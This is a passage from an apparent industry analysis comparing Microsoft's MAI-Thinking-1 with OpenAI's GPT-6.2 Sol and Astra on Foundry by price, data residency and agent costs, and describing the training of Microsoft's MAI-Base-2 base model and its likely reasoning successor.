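Customer experience adds a little more evidence. In Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, a developer of automated-driving software says it fine-tuned MAI Code 2 Flash on its past fixes for MISRA, a car-industry coding standard. The tuned model produced ready-to-use fixes in 44 percent of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, at less than a tenth of the cost. This is a real gain, but the company measured it only on cases the frontier models had got wrong. Any two models with different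 weaknesses would each solve some of the other's failures. To judge which is better overall, a buyer would also need to know how often the tuned model fails where the frontier models succeed.

### The choice on Foundry in late 2026

On the day of the Ignite announcements, 17 November, Microsoft (2026) also made OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generally available on Foundry. Sol is the more direct competitor for MAI-Thinking-1, because their prices are so close:

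| | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Public preview | Generally available | Generally available |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $2 / $8 | $2 / $10 | $8 / $40 |
| Place of processing | Global | Global, US, EU or Asia-Pacific | Global, US, EU or Asia-Pacific |
| Reserved capacity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input | Text | Text and images | Text and images |

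The OpenAI prices are for global deployments and shorter contexts. For long contexts, Microsoft doubles the input price and raises the output price by half.

A request with 10,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens costs $0.044 with MAI-Thinking-1, $0.050 with Sol and $0.200 with Astra. Sol would cost the same as MAI-Thinking-1 if it needed only 2,400 output tokens. Reasoning length could easily differ by 20 percent in either direction, so list price gives customers almost no reason to choose between MAI-Thinking-1 and Sol.

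For agents, Sol may even be cheaper. Microsoft charges $0.10 per million tokens for input that Sol can reuse, half of the unconfirmed price for MAI-Thinking-1, though it charges $2.50 per million to store the text in the first place. A coding agent with 67,000 new input tokens and 703,000 reused ones, which cost about $0.27 with MAI-Thinking-1, would pay

GPT-6.2 Sol: 67,000 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 + 703,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.24

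The higher price of Sol's output would offset some or all of this, depending on how much the agent writes. Sol's stored text lasts 30 minutes by default. Customers can keep it for 12 hours for $5 per million tokens, which suits an agent that stops work overnight.

Companies that need their data processed inside the European Union cannot use MAI-Thinking-1, but they can use Sol for 20 percent more than its global price.

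Microsoft advises customers to start with Astra for complex reasoning and high-stakes decisions, to evaluate Sol for production agents and frequent tasks, and to look at cost per task instead of price per token. It doesn't mention MAI-Thinking-1 in this advice, which is natural in an announcement about OpenAI's models. But Microsoft AI sells MAI-Thinking-1 for the same two jobs, reasoning and agents.

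MAI-Thinking-1's main remaining advantage is that it was not trained on the outputs of other companies' models. Customers whose lawyers object to such training may prefer it even if it performs worse than a rival at the same price. Customers who want a coding model from Microsoft can choose MAI Code 2 or its Flash version, and Dotson reports that both are generally available on GitHub. Microsoft also now offers Decision 1.1 for tasks that don't need long reasoning, such as sorting emails or routing support tickets. It picks from a fixed set of answers and attaches a confidence score, so the application can pass uncertain cases to a person or a larger model.

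### MAI-Base-2 and the next reasoning model

None of the seven Ignite models replaces MAI-Thinking-1. Its successor will probably be built on MAI-Base-2, a new base model whose initial training Microsoft AI (2026) described on 15 October. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters and 2.8 trillion in total, compared with 35 billion and about one trillion for MAI-Base-1. Microsoft plans to build its next generation of models on it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

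Microsoft trained the new model on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September, or about 608,000 chip-days, roughly 3.5 times as many as the main run of MAI-Base-1. The company says its training was also between 6.3 and 12.7 times as efficient, depending on the test. If the removable part of the prediction error shrinks as C^(−0.1), where C is the amount of compute, a tenfold efficiency gain, equivalent to ten times the compute, reduces that part by 1 − 10^(−0.1) = 0.21, or about a fifth. Microsoft used some of the efficiency gain to train a larger model instead of saving the money.

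Part of the improvement came from putting experts in every layer. Microsoft AI had rejected this design as too slow for MAI-Base-1, but its engineers have since improved how the software manages memory and divides work among the experts, which raised chip utilization in those layers from 24 to 35 percent. Microsoft AI also switched to Muon, a newer method for updating the parameters during training, and adapted it to reduce traffic between chips.

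Microsoft compared MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open model that had beaten MAI-Base-1 on all four of its text-prediction tests. Le Monde Informatique reports that MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less computation to reach comparable results, and that it beat every open-weight model Microsoft tried. Microsoft AI selected the test text and kept it private, so these tests, like the earlier ones, may favor its own models, although leads this large are harder to explain that way.

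Suleyman reportedly told staff at a town hall that MAI-Base-2 beats the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with about a quarter of the computation. Ehsan notes that this claim rests on private tests of how well the models predict text, and that Microsoft published no benchmarks, price or release date. The lead can also shrink, because Microsoft still has to train the base model to reason and assist, and OpenAI has years more experience with that training.

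By 24 November, Microsoft was training MAI-Base-2 with reinforcement learning, again without distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft says the model had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark and was on course to overtake GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks (Times of Oman, *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models*, 2026). The benchmark mixes public and private tests, and Microsoft has given no score on it for MAI-Thinking-1, so the gain between generations can't yet be quantified. It is probably large, because MAI-Thinking-1 kept up with the older Opus 4.6 on one coding test and trailed it on most others. But both target models already had successors, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which had been on sale for a week.

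A reasoning model based on MAI-Base-2 would cost more to run than MAI-Thinking-1, so it would not be a simple replacement. With 80 billion active parameters, it would need about 160 billion operations per token, 2.3 times as many as MAI-Thinking-1. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 13 Maia 200 chips instead of five. Microsoft could sell it at a higher price and keep MAI-Thinking-1 as the cheaper option, or use its outputs to train a smaller successor, since Microsoft already distills from its own models. The company has announced neither, but it plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to "trusted partners" through Foundry, which would give them more control than any Foundry customer has over MAI-Thinking-1.
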